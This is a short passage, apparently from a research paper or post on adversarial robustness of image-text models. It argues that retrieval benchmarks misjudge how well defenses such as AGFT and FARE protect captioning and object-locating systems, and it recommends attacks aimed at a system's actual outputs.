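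A defense's performance on retrieval can be a misleading guide to its performance on other tasks. AGFT does better than FARE on retrieval under attack, but FARE is the better choice for a captioning system.

Retrieval results can lead us to overestimate the risk when the right caption only drops to second place, or to underestimate it when a perturbation moves a box or a click but leaves the overall match between image and text intact.

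Retrieval is therefore a sensible screening test for new attacks, but a poor basis for calling a model robust. Developers of a system that locates objects or describes images should optimize attacks against the boxes or sentences it outputs. If they can run only one extra experiment, such an attack would be more informative than another retrieval benchmark.
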